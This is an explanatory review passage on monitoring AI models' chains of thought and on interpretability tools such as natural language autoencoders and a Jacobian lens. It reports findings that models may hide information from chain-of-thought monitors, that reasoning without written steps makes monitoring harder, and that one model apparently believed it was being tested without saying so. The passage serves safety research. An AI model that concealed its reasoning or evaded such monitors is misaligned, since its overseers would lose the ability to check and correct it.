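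A chain of thought can also be useful without being a full account. A monitor that wants to know whether a model cheated on a test doesn't need every step of the calculation. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore tests what a reader can work out from the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe its three kinds of test:

- Researchers change something in some of the prompts, and the reader has to tell which ones.
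- The model answers a hard question correctly, and the reader has to say which reasoning steps it used.
- The reader has to predict some property of the model's response.

In practical settings, monitors that read the chain did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains usually revealed more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models struggled to complete tasks that required reasoning in text while hiding something from a monitor. This supports the argument from necessity, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that models trained specifically to hide information would eventually succeed.

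More recent findings are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what one contains. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over the chain. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

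*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change in Anthropic's own models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model can improve in this way by making better use of its existing layers, so tracking depth alone would not reveal the improvement.

Training might also make chains more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three failures: the chain may leave out relevant information, the chain may contain it in a form that nobody understands, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. The first is especially serious because no monitor can recover missing information from the chain. Training explicitly for monitorability improved it across several settings, including in models whose chains had become less informative. So supervising the written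 steps doesn't always make them more misleading, a risk that worried Korbak and colleagues. It is still unclear whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### Can people understand a computation they did not prescribe?

The trade-off would matter less if people could read the internal computation directly. Researchers have sometimes managed this in small networks that didn't have to follow a step-by-step trajectory. Li and colleagues identified pairwise combination in transformers tracking shuffles, and He and colleagues found a ten-connection circuit for Bellman-Ford.

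Rodionov and Prokhorenkova hoped, more ambitiously, to learn new algorithms from networks left free to find their own. So far, researchers have mostly recognised algorithms they already had in mind. Theory had already predicted the ten-connection circuit, and Li and colleagues began with four candidate algorithms and checked which one fitted. A procedure that nobody has thought of is much harder to recognise, and a network that runs one may also use a messy mixture of methods with no short description.

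Large models have proved difficult to explain fully. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

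#### Turning hidden vectors into text

One of the more promising tools translates a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model for this:

1. The first copy receives a hidden vector from a middle-to-late layer of the original model and writes a description of it.
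2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the second to reconstruct vectors better.

As Anthropic explains, nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the vector really encodes. Reconstruction is the substitute. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average vector, the score is

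$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Initial training on summaries of text gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by starting from the summaries and penalising the first copy for drifting too far. Because of the same risk, Sheffield and colleagues would not count a latent-reasoning model as readable just because it passed its vectors through such a translator at every step. If the text preserved the vectors almost perfectly, it could be an arbitrary encoding that only looked like English.

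Editing a description shows whether it captures something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A description of the model's vector at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's vector. When the change was strong enough, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

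The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check their conclusions with other methods.

Used this way, the tool has revealed things the written text left out. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used it to find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

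Each description covers only one vector at one layer, far less than every step between question and answer. Other tools target intermediate results more directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The original averages estimates, some very noisy, from many positions in the text. The new version groups similar vectors, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate values that models use in their reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, although Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

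In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that concern about models reasoning without words had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring their internal activity directly.
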